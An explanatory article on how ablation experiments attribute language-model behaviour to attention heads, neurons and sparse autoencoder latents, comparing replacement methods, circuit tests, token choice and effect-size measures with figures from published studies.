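# Ablation experiments for causal attribution in language models: design, sample size, measures and errors of interpretation

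## What is an ablation experiment, and what effect does it measure?

An ablation experiment disables one part of a language model while the model runs and measures how much the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks, run these experiments to find out which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. If a model normally completes a sentence correctly but does worse when an experimenter overwrites the output of one part, then that part was contributing to the correct completion.

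To learn whether a model's output depends on a representation, one has to change the representation, because observation alone cannot show this. For example, an analyst can train a small classifier to read the grammatical number of a noun from a model's internal activations. Even if the classifier succeeds, the representation may hold that information by coincidence, without the model ever using it, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

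### The parts one can remove

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer of the network then adds something to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and describe it as simply the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one unnormalised score for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total gives the probabilities for the next token:

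p(token i) = exp(logit i) / Σ exp(logit j), with the sum over the whole vocabulary.

Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current position. Textbooks describe the layer as concatenating its heads' outputs and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as running each head separately and adding the results, so an experimenter can delete one head's term from the sum and leave the layer's other heads as they were. The feed-forward units, or neurons, make up the other half of the layer and work on one position at a time.

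The concepts an analyst cares about often do not correspond to a model's heads and neurons. Researchers can instead ablate directions, called latents, from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations by combining a few latents at a time from a learned dictionary. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Successor Heads* for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "13" into "14". For each number, they deleted one latent at a time from the rebuilt activation and found which deletion most lowered the probability of the next number. The latent with the largest effect was usually shared with other numbers ending in the same digit. Such an experiment tests the dictionary as well as the model, because the latents are produced by training the autoencoder.

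### The effect on one example

The right continuation of the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" is "Mary", which a model can produce by copying the name from earlier in the sentence. Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification and have studied it closely in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a class of heads in that model called name movers, which act at the last token and copy whatever they attend to. On 500 prompts of this form, the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name.

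An experimenter who wants to know what one such head contributes runs the model twice. The first run is an ordinary one. In the second, the experimenter overwrites the head's output at the last token with a replacement value and lets the later layers compute on the altered stream. The weights of the model stay as they were. To take made-up numbers, suppose that "Mary" has a probability of 0.60 in the ordinary run and 0.45 in the altered one. Log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct token, rises from 0.51 to 0.80 nats, so the ablation effect on this example is 0.29 nats. In symbols, with x for the input, r for the replacement value and L for the loss:

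effect(x, r) = L(x, component set to r) − L(x)

A positive effect means that the model did worse without the head, and a negative effect, which sometimes occurs, means that it did better. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) reverse the comparison, subtracting the altered run from the ordinary one. The sign of a published effect therefore depends on the formula and on whether the chosen score goes up or down as the model improves.

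Once the prompt and the replacement value are fixed, the effect of an ablation can be measured exactly, because the experimenter can run the model on the same prompt with and without the ablation. Vig and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Uncertainty arises when the experimenter generalizes beyond that one prompt.

### The average, and what it is an average over

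Researchers usually want a statement of the form "this head matters for copying names", and for that they average:

average effect = E[effect(x, r)], with x drawn from a distribution of inputs and r from a distribution of replacement values.

The definition of the effect includes both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of replacements. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the importance score of a component as a random variable, because its value changes with the prompt and with where the replacement comes from. An experiment with a finite set of prompts estimates the mean of that variable. How widely the effect varies between inputs is a separate question. A report of "the effect of head 9" is incomplete unless it names the inputs and the replacements.

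The effect of an ablation depends on the inputs. Removing a head that copies names, for example, should have little effect on a passage without names. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested how well effects carry over from one kind of text to another. They removed attention heads one at a time from a translation model and from BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then repeated the removals on test text from other domains. The correlation between the effects on the two kinds of text was above 0.5. Heads that mattered on one kind of text therefore tended to matter on the other, but the size of a head's effect still varied with the text.

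The replacement values determine which information is removed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Overwriting an activation with its value from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of statement. Using a value from the Italian version of the sentence changes the language. Zeros disturb whatever information the activation carried. In the case of John and Mary, suppose that a second replacement value leaves the probability of "Mary" at 0.54, for an effect of 0.11 nats. If the experimenter draws the two values equally often, the average effect is 0.20 nats. Drawing the more damaging value three times out of four raises the average to 0.24 nats, even though the model, head and prompt are the same.

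Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to remove the need to choose a distribution of replacement values. They measure the best performance the model could achieve without the component by finding the single constant that, when substituted for the component's output, harms performance least on average. The experimenter must still choose a distribution of inputs, which now determines both the constant and the average performance.

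### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating one part of an otherwise intact model tests whether that part is necessary for a behaviour. Ablating everything except that part tests whether it is sufficient. Sufficiency tests in this strict form make most sense for circuits (small sets of components and connections that researchers claim carry out one behaviour), because a single attention head can rarely do anything on its own.

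Sufficiency also refers to a milder design. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, on which it gives the wrong answer, and replaces one component's value with its value from the clean prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and call the opposite, writing corrupted values into a clean run, noising. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, lists noising under necessity, denoising under sufficiency, and zero ablation under "component-removal effect".

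The labels are useful, but a component that is "sufficient" in this sense may still depend on others. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a small invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone in a corrupted run recovers the answer because the neuron's clean value already includes the effect of the head, so the result doesn't show that the head is dispensable. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, add that restoring a circuit's components lets the clean signal travel onwards through connections outside the circuit. If the experimenter instead runs the clean prompt and corrupts every connection outside the circuit, the signal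 can flow only through the circuit, which makes this the harder test and the one that justifies calling the circuit "sufficient".

Necessity and sufficiency also differ because components combine. If a model needs both A and B for an answer, removing either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't recover it. If either A or B is enough on its own, the answer survives the removal of one, and restoring one in a corrupted run recovers it.

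Real models contain a good deal of such redundancy. In the translation model of Michel and colleagues, the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) has 96 self-attention heads. When the researchers removed these heads one at a time, only 8 of the removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those 8 improved it. Almost all of the heads therefore look unnecessary, but removing a single head can show only that it is unnecessary while the others are present. In the last layer of the attention that links the two halves of the model, keeping only the best head lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, by at least 13.5 points from the intact model's 36.

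### Total, direct and indirect effects

Ablation researchers borrow statisticians' terms for effects that pass through an intermediate step. In a diagram of these effects, one arrow runs from the input to the component and another from the component to the output. A third arrow runs directly from the input to the output and represents every route through the model that avoids the component. Vig and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on their health, so the drug affects health both directly and through the aspirin.

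One example in language models uses the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When "nurse" was changed to "man", the probabilities were about 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes "nurse" to "man" but holds one component of the model at the value it had under "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps "nurse" in the prompt and sets only that component to the value it would have had under "man".

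The indirect effect is thus an ablation effect with one particular replacement value. Using zero or an average instead fits the same formula, but the result can no longer be interpreted as a share of the effect of changing the input, because in general no alternative input would have produced that value. The direct and indirect effects also need not add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that they nearly did, and called this surprising for such a nonlinear model.

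The term "direct effect" can cause confusion because in circuit research it often has a second meaning, the part of a component's contribution that reaches the logits through the residual stream without being processed by later layers. An ablation measures this part together with the effects that pass through later layers, including any changes in those layers that offset the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated. An ablation effect can therefore be smaller than the contribution the component was making before its removal.

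### Origins

Mueller and colleagues trace the practice of removing parts of neural networks to the late 1980s, when researchers pruned networks to make them small enough for a person to understand. The 2019 study by Michel and colleagues continued this pruning work, with efficiency as one of its aims. They multiplied a head's output by zero, recorded the loss in performance, and then removed heads from the whole model in order of a gradient-based importance score. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when they removed more. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster. The study showed more about how many heads a model can do without than about what any head computes.

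In 2020, Vig and colleagues shifted the aim from finding parts a model could do without to explaining a behaviour. They computed indirect effects on gender bias for individual neurons and heads, and found that in GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144. Activation patching, which became a standard tool over the next few years, follows the same logic. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs: a clean run that stores the activations, a corrupted run, and a corrupted run with one stored activation put back. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda use "ablation" mainly for setting activations to zero, whereas Miller and colleagues treat patching as one kind of ablation. The wider usage is more practical because all these methods overwrite an activation and compare outputs.

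### The choices in one experiment

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation of a circuit, plus the choice of measure. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. The following are the decisions for a general experiment, with the name-copying head as the example.

| Choice | In the copying case | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
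| Behaviour | Completing the sentence with "Mary" | Predicting the next token in ordinary text |
| Part | One name-mover head | The connection from that head to one later component |
| Replacement value | The head's output on a sentence with other names | Zero, or the head's average output |
| Place | The last token | Every token |
| Measure | Rise in log-loss on "Mary" | Whether the top token changes |
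| Examples | Fresh sentences with many names and templates | The sentences that first drew attention to the head |
| Controls | The same procedure on another head in that layer | The same procedure on an untrained model |

Each entry narrows the claim. Ablating the whole head changes the input to every later component, so the measured effect combines all the uses the model makes of the head's output, while ablating one connection isolates one use. Overwriting the output at every token, rather than only the last, would also include the effects of what the head does at "office" or "book". The choice of measure can change the conclusion too. In the made-up example, the effect was 0.29 nats, but "Mary", with a probability of 0.45, may well still be the most probable token, in which case a count of changed answers would show no effect.

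Experimenters can most easily bias a result in their favor through their choice of examples. A head chosen because it did well on certain sentences will tend to look good on those same sentences. When Michel and colleagues cut layers down to their single best head, they guarded against this by choosing the head on one set of text and measuring the damage on another. The change in performance was not statistically significant in any of BERT's layers, but it was significant in half of the translation model's layers.

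Controls test whether a measured effect has an uninteresting explanation. Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 small with random weights. The total effect of swapping the subject's gender was 0.12, compared with 112 in the trained model, and it was not concentrated in a few heads as it was in the trained model, so both the size and the concentration of the effect had come from training. For the name mover, the natural comparison is with other heads in its layer. If overwriting an arbitrary neighbour in the same way also has an effect of about 0.29 nats, the experiment has measured the model's general sensitivity to interference and has found nothing special about the head that copies names.

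## What should replace the removed part, and at which tokens?

Researchers mostly choose among five kinds of replacement value. The choice can change the measured effect of an attention head severalfold, even with the same model and prompts.

### Five replacement values

The methods are easiest to compare if one splits an activation into two parts. Write a(x) for the component's output on input x, μ for its average over the chosen distribution of inputs, and δ(x) for the deviation that is specific to this input:

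a(x) = μ + δ(x), where δ(x) averages to zero over the inputs.

The constant part μ carries no information about which prompt the model is reading. The later layers may still depend on it, because it was always present during training.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, so later layers lose both the mean output μ and δ(x), the deviation from that mean on input x. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, which the experimenter gets by averaging the component's outputs over many inputs, so later layers lose only δ(x).

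In resample ablation, the experimenter picks another input x′ at random from the same distribution and replaces the component's output with its output on x′. This keeps the constant part and removes δ(x), but it adds δ(x′), which is information about the wrong prompt. Counterfactual ablation also takes the replacement from a second input, written x̃ below, but the experimenter builds x̃ to match the original in everything except the fact under study. For the John and Mary prompt, x̃ would have the same wording and different names.

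Optimal ablation replaces the removed part with a\*, the constant that least harms the model's predictions. Li and Janson find a\* by gradient descent, starting from the mean and bringing the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's.

| Method | Value written | Change in the activation | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −μ − δ(x) | How the model performs with nothing in this place |
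| Mean | μ | −δ(x) | Whether the variation between inputs matters |
| Resample | μ + δ(x′) | δ(x′) − δ(x) | How much a value from an unrelated input misleads the model |
| Counterfactual | μ + δ(x̃) | δ(x̃) − δ(x) | Whether the component carries the fact that the experimenter changed |
| Optimal | a\* | a\* − μ − δ(x) | How well the rest of the model could do with a fixed value here |

Mean ablation leaves in place any information that is constant across the prompts, so what it removes depends on the prompt set. If every prompt calls for a name, for example, μ includes the information that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues regard this as an advantage of mean and resample ablation, since it lets a researcher study one narrow task while ignoring, for instance, generic grammar. However, a head that the model needs to produce any name at all can show no effect under mean ablation.

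### A one-number example

Suppose the activation is a single number that takes the values 4 and 6 equally often, so its mean is 5. Zero ablation changes it by −4 or −6. The average squared change is 26, of which 25 comes from removing the mean and 1 from removing the variation. Mean ablation changes it by +1 or −1, so the average squared change is 1.

Under resample ablation, half of the random draws match the original value and change nothing. The other half change it by 2, so the average squared change is 2, twice that of mean ablation. The doubling holds for any distribution because the original and resampled values are independent and each has variance σ², so their difference has variance 2σ². Under mean ablation, only the original value varies, so the average squared change is σ².

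For counterfactual pairs, the same calculation includes the correlation ρ between the deviation on a prompt and the deviation on its partner, and the variance of the disturbance is 2σ²(1 − ρ). If the partner always turns a 4 into a 6 and a 6 into a 4, ρ is −1 and the variance is 4σ². If the component's output does not depend on the fact that differs between the two prompts, ρ is close to 1 and the disturbance is close to zero. The design is therefore selective, because it mainly disturbs components that respond to that fact.

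Resample ablation and mean ablation differ only in how many other inputs the experimenter averages to get the replacement. With n inputs, the disturbance has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). Using one input gives resample ablation, and using a very large number approximates true mean ablation. A mean over a few prompts still contains some features specific to those prompts.

The harm a disturbance does depends on how the later layers use the activation, as well as on the size of the disturbance. Suppose the activation is normally 4 or 6, and the later layers compute only its squared distance from 5. Both values give 1, so resampling does no harm. Mean ablation replaces the activation with 5, a value that never normally occurs, and the result drops to 0. The optimal constant is 4 or 6, and either leaves the result unchanged. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the output depends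 linearly on the activation and the score is squared distance. They note that in other cases it can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can reduce a model's performance. It can remove information about the input that later layers need (deletion), or it can supply false information (spoofing). A spoofed value can make the model treat the input as a different one. It can also conflict with the information from other components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

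Their illustration is a model with two possible inputs and two labels, which relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the component's information were missing, a sensible output would be 50% for each label. If the experimenter instead writes in the component's value from the other input, the model confidently gives the wrong label. One can score the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If, to use made-up numbers, the intact model assigns 0.99 to the correct label, the even split is 0.64 nats from the intact output and the confident mistake is 4.5 nats from it. Resampling produces the mistake half the time, so it averages 2.25 nats, more than three times the divergence from removing the information alone.

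A researcher who wants to know what information a component supplies is interested in the effect of deletion. Li and Janson argue that the optimal constant, the one that does the least damage, also causes the least spoofing. Every constant removes all information about the input, so any extra damage from one constant over another must come from spoofing. A random replacement drawn independently of the input cannot do better, because its average damage over many values is never lower than the damage from the best single value.

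One experiment tested how much this matters in practice by ablating each of the 156 attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on indirect object identification. The effect of each ablation is the KL divergence between the intact and the ablated model's predictions. In the table, "counterfactual mean" is an average taken over the prompts with altered names.

| Replacement | Mean effect over components | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
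|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, zero ablation gave an effect nine times as large as optimal ablation. Optimal ablation's effects are smaller than those of zero, mean and resample ablation by mathematical necessity, so their size is not evidence that the method is better. The rank correlations are more informative. Optimal ablation ranks the components in nearly the same order as counterfactual ablation, which uses the most carefully matched replacements, but it doesn't need matched prompts. Zero ablation's ranking agrees least with that of counterfactual ablation, so a researcher who used zeros to pick the ten most important heads could get a noticeably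 different list.

Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard for comparison. Its replacement still depends on the input, so it can leave useful information behind, and it requires prompts that line up token by token. Li and Janson give examples where no such partner exists. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so the experimenter would write the activation for "a" over the one for "city". Swapping two steps in a set of directions or misspelling a word also misaligns the tokens. Randomly paired prompts can have the same problem. Resampling did relatively little damage on prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which all share one template, and much more on the name prompts, whose templates differ in structure.

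### The same circuit under different rules

When researchers test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it, so the replacement rule applies to most of the model at once. Li and Janson searched for circuits whose predictions stay close to GPT-2 small's. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections kept, the best circuit for the name task had a loss under optimal ablation that was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

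The replacement rule also affected how hand-traced circuits compared with automatically found ones. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% below that of the hand-traced name circuit. Under the older rules, automatic searches found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% below that of the hand-traced circuit. Li and Janson infer that the older rules exaggerate the damage from ablation, since people who had studied the mechanism closely are unlikely to have missed most of it.

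A less favourable explanation for the gap is that training a constant for every ablated component gives the experimenter many adjustable numbers, which may help the circuit do the task in a way that the intact model does not. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Michel and colleagues found redundancy among attention heads, which weakens that argument.

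Miller and colleagues tested the same hand-traced name circuit with different ablation methods. Their score is the logit gap between the right and wrong names with everything outside the circuit ablated, as a percentage of the gap in the intact model. The original study had used mean ablation at selected tokens and reported 87%. Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation when applied to whole components. Ablating at every token also lowered the score. Ablating connections instead of components raised it, in one version to a median well above 100%. Other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

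Smaller details also affected the score. The original test had computed its means from about seven examples per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more, which fits the 1 + 1/n formula above. Prompts in which the repeated name came first scored higher than those in which it came second. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's average gap gave a lower figure than computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging the percentages. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but failed to on many individual prompts.

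The choice of replacement can determine whether an experiment finds an effect. A small spare-time study posted on an online forum looked for the attention head behind one sparse autoencoder latent in Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. The latent responded to the second occurrence of a repeated token. On 2,000 artificial sequences containing such repetitions, zeroing one head in layer 12 cut the latent's activity by 57%, which suggested a single-head mechanism. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead raised the activity by 7%. For another latent, ablating a different head reduced activity by about 30% with either method.

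The author concluded that the zero-ablation result was an artefact of giving the later layers an unnatural input. That may be right, but the mean came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If the head signals that a repetition has occurred, that signal is part of μ, and mean ablation would preserve it. Taking the mean over similar sequences without repetitions would have tested this. The study covers one layer of one model and did not include resampling, so it is better evidence that the methods can disagree than that either result is correct.

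### The case for zero ablation

Zero ablation is usually the crudest option for attributing a specific piece of information to a component, but it is the direct test of complete removal. Every other method leaves in place something the component normally supplies, or substitutes a constant chosen to be harmless. Leaving a head's average output in the residual stream, for example, does not fully test the claim that a model can work without that head.

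Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known because its makers compiled a short program into its weights. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. Its attention head needs the token positions, which it receives over a connection from the input. Position codes are the same for every text, so resampling that connection changes nothing, while zeroing it removes information the program uses.

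Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic search methods on this model and counted the connection as part of the true circuit. The methods used resampling, or an approximation of it, and did not fully recover that circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that resampling implies, all three recovered it perfectly. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues make a similar distinction for the name task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism for determining that the next word should be a name, and mean ablation suits one who takes that as given.

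Researchers also still use zeros on more recent models. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that become active when developers train a model to write out long chains of reasoning. As a causal test, they set the outputs of roughly five to ten heads to zero and ran the model on mathematics and science benchmarks. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the "reasoning heads" lowered the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%. Removing heads identified on trivia questions lowered the scores on AIME and the three other benchmarks to zero. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

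A collapse to zero on every benchmark shows that the small model could not function without those outputs, but not what the heads were computing. The heads may perform a computation that every task needs, or the later layers may only depend on a large constant that the heads contribute. Mean ablation could help distinguish these explanations. If the scores recovered when the heads' outputs were replaced with their averages, the constant would be the more likely explanation. The drop from 30.0% to 26.6% could have the same two explanations, though the sizes of these effects also raise questions about sampling error.

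A zero is less artificial in two cases. The first is a model trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, so that the later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. However, Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages the model to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to attribute behaviour to any one of them. The second case is a sparse autoencoder latent. A latent is inactive at most tokens, so zero is its ordinary value, and zeroing it tests what the model would have done if the latent had not fired.

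### Removing words from a prompt

The same problem arises when an experimenter ablates part of the input instead of part of the network. Suppose we want to measure how much "Eiffel" contributes to the answer "Paris" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Deleting the word shifts everything after it by at least one position and leaves a sentence about an unspecified tower. Replacing it with a blank or a mask symbol produces text unlike most of the model's training data. Either way, the change in output combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of unusual text.

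Researchers who study the importance of input features call this the out-of-distribution problem, and Li and Janson cite Hase and colleagues (2021) among those who have documented it. Zeros, averages, random draws and added noise can all create inputs that never occur, and the importance scores may then reflect how the model behaves on meaningless inputs. One remedy is to draw the replacement from its conditional distribution, which for text means choosing a word that is likely given the rest of the input. This keeps the input natural, but it may put the removed word back. In a sentence about a city, for example, the most likely word before "Tower" may be "Eiffel" again. Another remedy is to train the model to accept a neutral symbol for missing words, but the experiment then describes the retrained model rather than the original.

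The idea of a natural input is harder to apply inside a network. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so overwriting it nearly always creates a combination that the model would not have produced. Unnaturalness therefore cannot separate bad interventions from good ones. The criterion should be whether the new value gives later layers false information about the input. Even a perfectly natural value can do this, as when a component's output indicates the wrong one of two inputs.

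Their experiment on factual recall shows that a poor choice of replacement at the input can leave information behind. Causal tracing corrupts a run of the model and then restores one part at a time. In its established form, the experimenter corrupts the run by adding random noise to the vectors for the tokens of a sentence's subject. This leaves traces of the subject, which replacing the vectors with a constant would remove. In GPT-2 XL, noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and a trained constant reduced it to 8.7%.

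The layers with the largest effect stood out more clearly with the constant than with noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the best five-layer window under noise recovered 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson took these measurements on the 40% of prompts not used to train the constant.

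### Which tokens to overwrite

A component has an activation at every token, so the experimenter has to decide at which tokens to overwrite it. When a head has a known role at one position, such as the name mover at the last token, the hypothesis determines the choice. In other cases, the details of how the activation is overwritten can let information leak in or break something unrelated.

Li and Janson computed a separate mean activation for each token position over 20,000 prompts, because activations at the third token, for example, tend to differ from those at the tenth. But the prompts varied in length, and at the last position of the longest prompt the mean was that prompt's own activation, so later layers still received the information that the ablation was meant to remove. They solved this by computing one mean across all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. For resampling,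 they had to add padding tokens to the borrowed prompt whenever it was too short.

They also did not ablate the start token. In many models, every text begins with the same token, and attention heads may read from it when no other token gives a strong signal. Its activation is identical for all inputs, so it carries no information that an ablation should remove, and zeroing it would disrupt the model's normal processing.

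Position-by-position replacement works only if each position plays a similar role in every text, as it does in a set of similar short prompts. In ordinary text, the thirtieth token may be anything. Li and Janson therefore used one constant per component at all positions after the start token in their circuit experiments, and still obtained lower losses than the position-specific versions of the other methods. They consider using the same constant across positions essential for moving from artificial prompts to natural text.

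### When the dictionary chooses the token

Choosing the token is harder for sparse autoencoder latents, because a latent may fire at dozens or hundreds of scattered tokens. Researchers usually measure its effect at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the strength of firing depends on the autoencoder. The same latent can fire most strongly at different tokens in two autoencoders trained on the same model. Comparing its effects then mixes differences between the autoencoders with differences between the tokens.

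To measure how often this happens, Noël trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and another six on Gemma-3-1B. The autoencoders in each set started from the same random values, so a given latent began as the same direction in all six. Each differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate, how many latents could fire at once or the order of the training text. Noël ablated a latent by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream and recorded the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after.

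On 384 passages of 512 tokens, any two dictionaries gave the same token for only 13.9% of latents in the larger model and 11.3% in the smaller one. In the larger model, agreement was about four times the 3.5% expected from picking at random among the tokens where the latent fires, but still far too low for a comparison that assumes the dictionaries give the same token.

To measure how much this matters, Noël split the variation in measured effects into components. One component comes from latents that have large effects in every dictionary, and another from dictionaries that give larger effects for latents in general. The remaining variation includes an interaction, in which a latent has a relatively large effect in one dictionary and a relatively small effect in another. Readers would naturally take this interaction to mean that the dictionaries give conflicting evidence about what the latent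 does.

| Model | Latents compared | Interaction, each dictionary at its own tokens | Interaction, all dictionaries at shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% of variance | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% of variance | 2.4% |

With shared tokens, nearly all of the apparent disagreement disappeared. The 0.0% means "too small to distinguish from zero", because the estimation method sets negative estimates to zero. Rankings of latents carried over better from one dictionary to another, but Noël notes that this follows arithmetically from the smaller interaction, so it isn't independent evidence.

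The rule for choosing shared tokens is an obvious weak point of the comparison. Noël ranked candidate tokens by the weakest activation among the six dictionaries, which ensures that the latent fires in all of them but also biases the selection towards tokens on which they already agree. A second rule, fixed in advance along with the criteria for failure, started from the tokens that activated the latent most strongly in each dictionary and kept those on which it fired in all six, however weakly. The interaction stayed at 0.0% in the larger model and rose to 6.3% in the smaller one, Gemma-3-1B. Part of the improvement in Gemma-3-1B therefore came from the selection rule, and with only 36 latents left, the gain in ranking consistency in that model was no longer distinguishable from zero.

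Both columns of the table leave out latents that did not fire at enough common tokens in all six dictionaries. Those latents vary most in which tokens activate them. On the full sample, with each dictionary measured at its own tokens, the interaction was 18.4% in the larger model and 24.8% in the smaller one, so the table probably understates the problem.

The small autoencoders were trained on only 12 million tokens each and may have been undertrained, so Noël also checked six dictionaries that Google had released for Gemma-2-2B, trained on billions of tokens. After matching latents by the similarity of their directions, pairs of these dictionaries selected the same token for 30% to 48% of matched latents. In one pair examined closely, agreement reached only 60.2% even among near-duplicates. This confirms that mature dictionaries also select different tokens. Whether sharing tokens would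 remove their disagreement remains untested, because the variance analysis needs dictionaries with a shared starting point, which the released ones lack. The whole study also covers only a single family of models.

Measuring at several tokens addresses the problem, but adding more text does not. When Noël enlarged the corpus from 96 passages to 384 and then 1,536, agreement on the token in the larger model fell from 18.1% to 13.9% to 10.0%, because a longer corpus has more places where disagreement can occur. In an analysis of the larger model on the smallest corpus, differences between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary made up 67.4% of all variance. Position in the passage and strength of firing explained almost none of it. Measuring at a single token therefore gives a poor summary of a latent's effect, even within one dictionary.

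Few papers give readers enough detail to check which tokens were used. Noël reviewed five papers that zero a single latent and report the size of the effect. One used a single hand-picked token, and the other four did not state a position in the sections Noël reviewed. An earlier draft of Noël's own paper also omitted the position and concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent. Noël withdrew that claim after measuring at shared tokens.

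### The size of the disturbance and special tokens

A latent that fires strongly adds a long vector to the residual stream, and removing a long vector disturbs the model more than removing a short one. In Noël's data, the median length of the removed vector was 3.60 for the 10% of latents that fired least often and 14.76 for the 10% that fired most often. The raw effects of these two groups therefore come from interventions of very different sizes.

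Correcting for the size of the removed vector reversed one result. Noël tested whether the rarest latents of a trained dictionary have larger effects than latents of similar frequency in an untrained, random dictionary. In raw KL divergence, the trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.96). After each effect was divided by the length of the removed vector, the ratio was 1.69 (interval 1.17 to 2.50). Both analyses used the same 40 trained and 35 random latents, and either one alone would have supported a confident conclusion that the other contradicts.

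Noël recommends the corrected figure, but the two figures measure different things. The raw effect reflects what the latent contributed at its actual strength, so a latent that barely fires should have a small one. The corrected effect measures how sensitive the model is to a disturbance in that direction. Dividing by the disturbance's length corrects for size only imperfectly, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length when disturbances are small. Doubling a small disturbance therefore roughly quadruples the raw effect and still doubles the corrected one. Reporting both figures, along with the lengths, lets a reader see whether a conclusion depends on the correction. A control ablation with a disturbance of the same size accounts for size without dividing by length.

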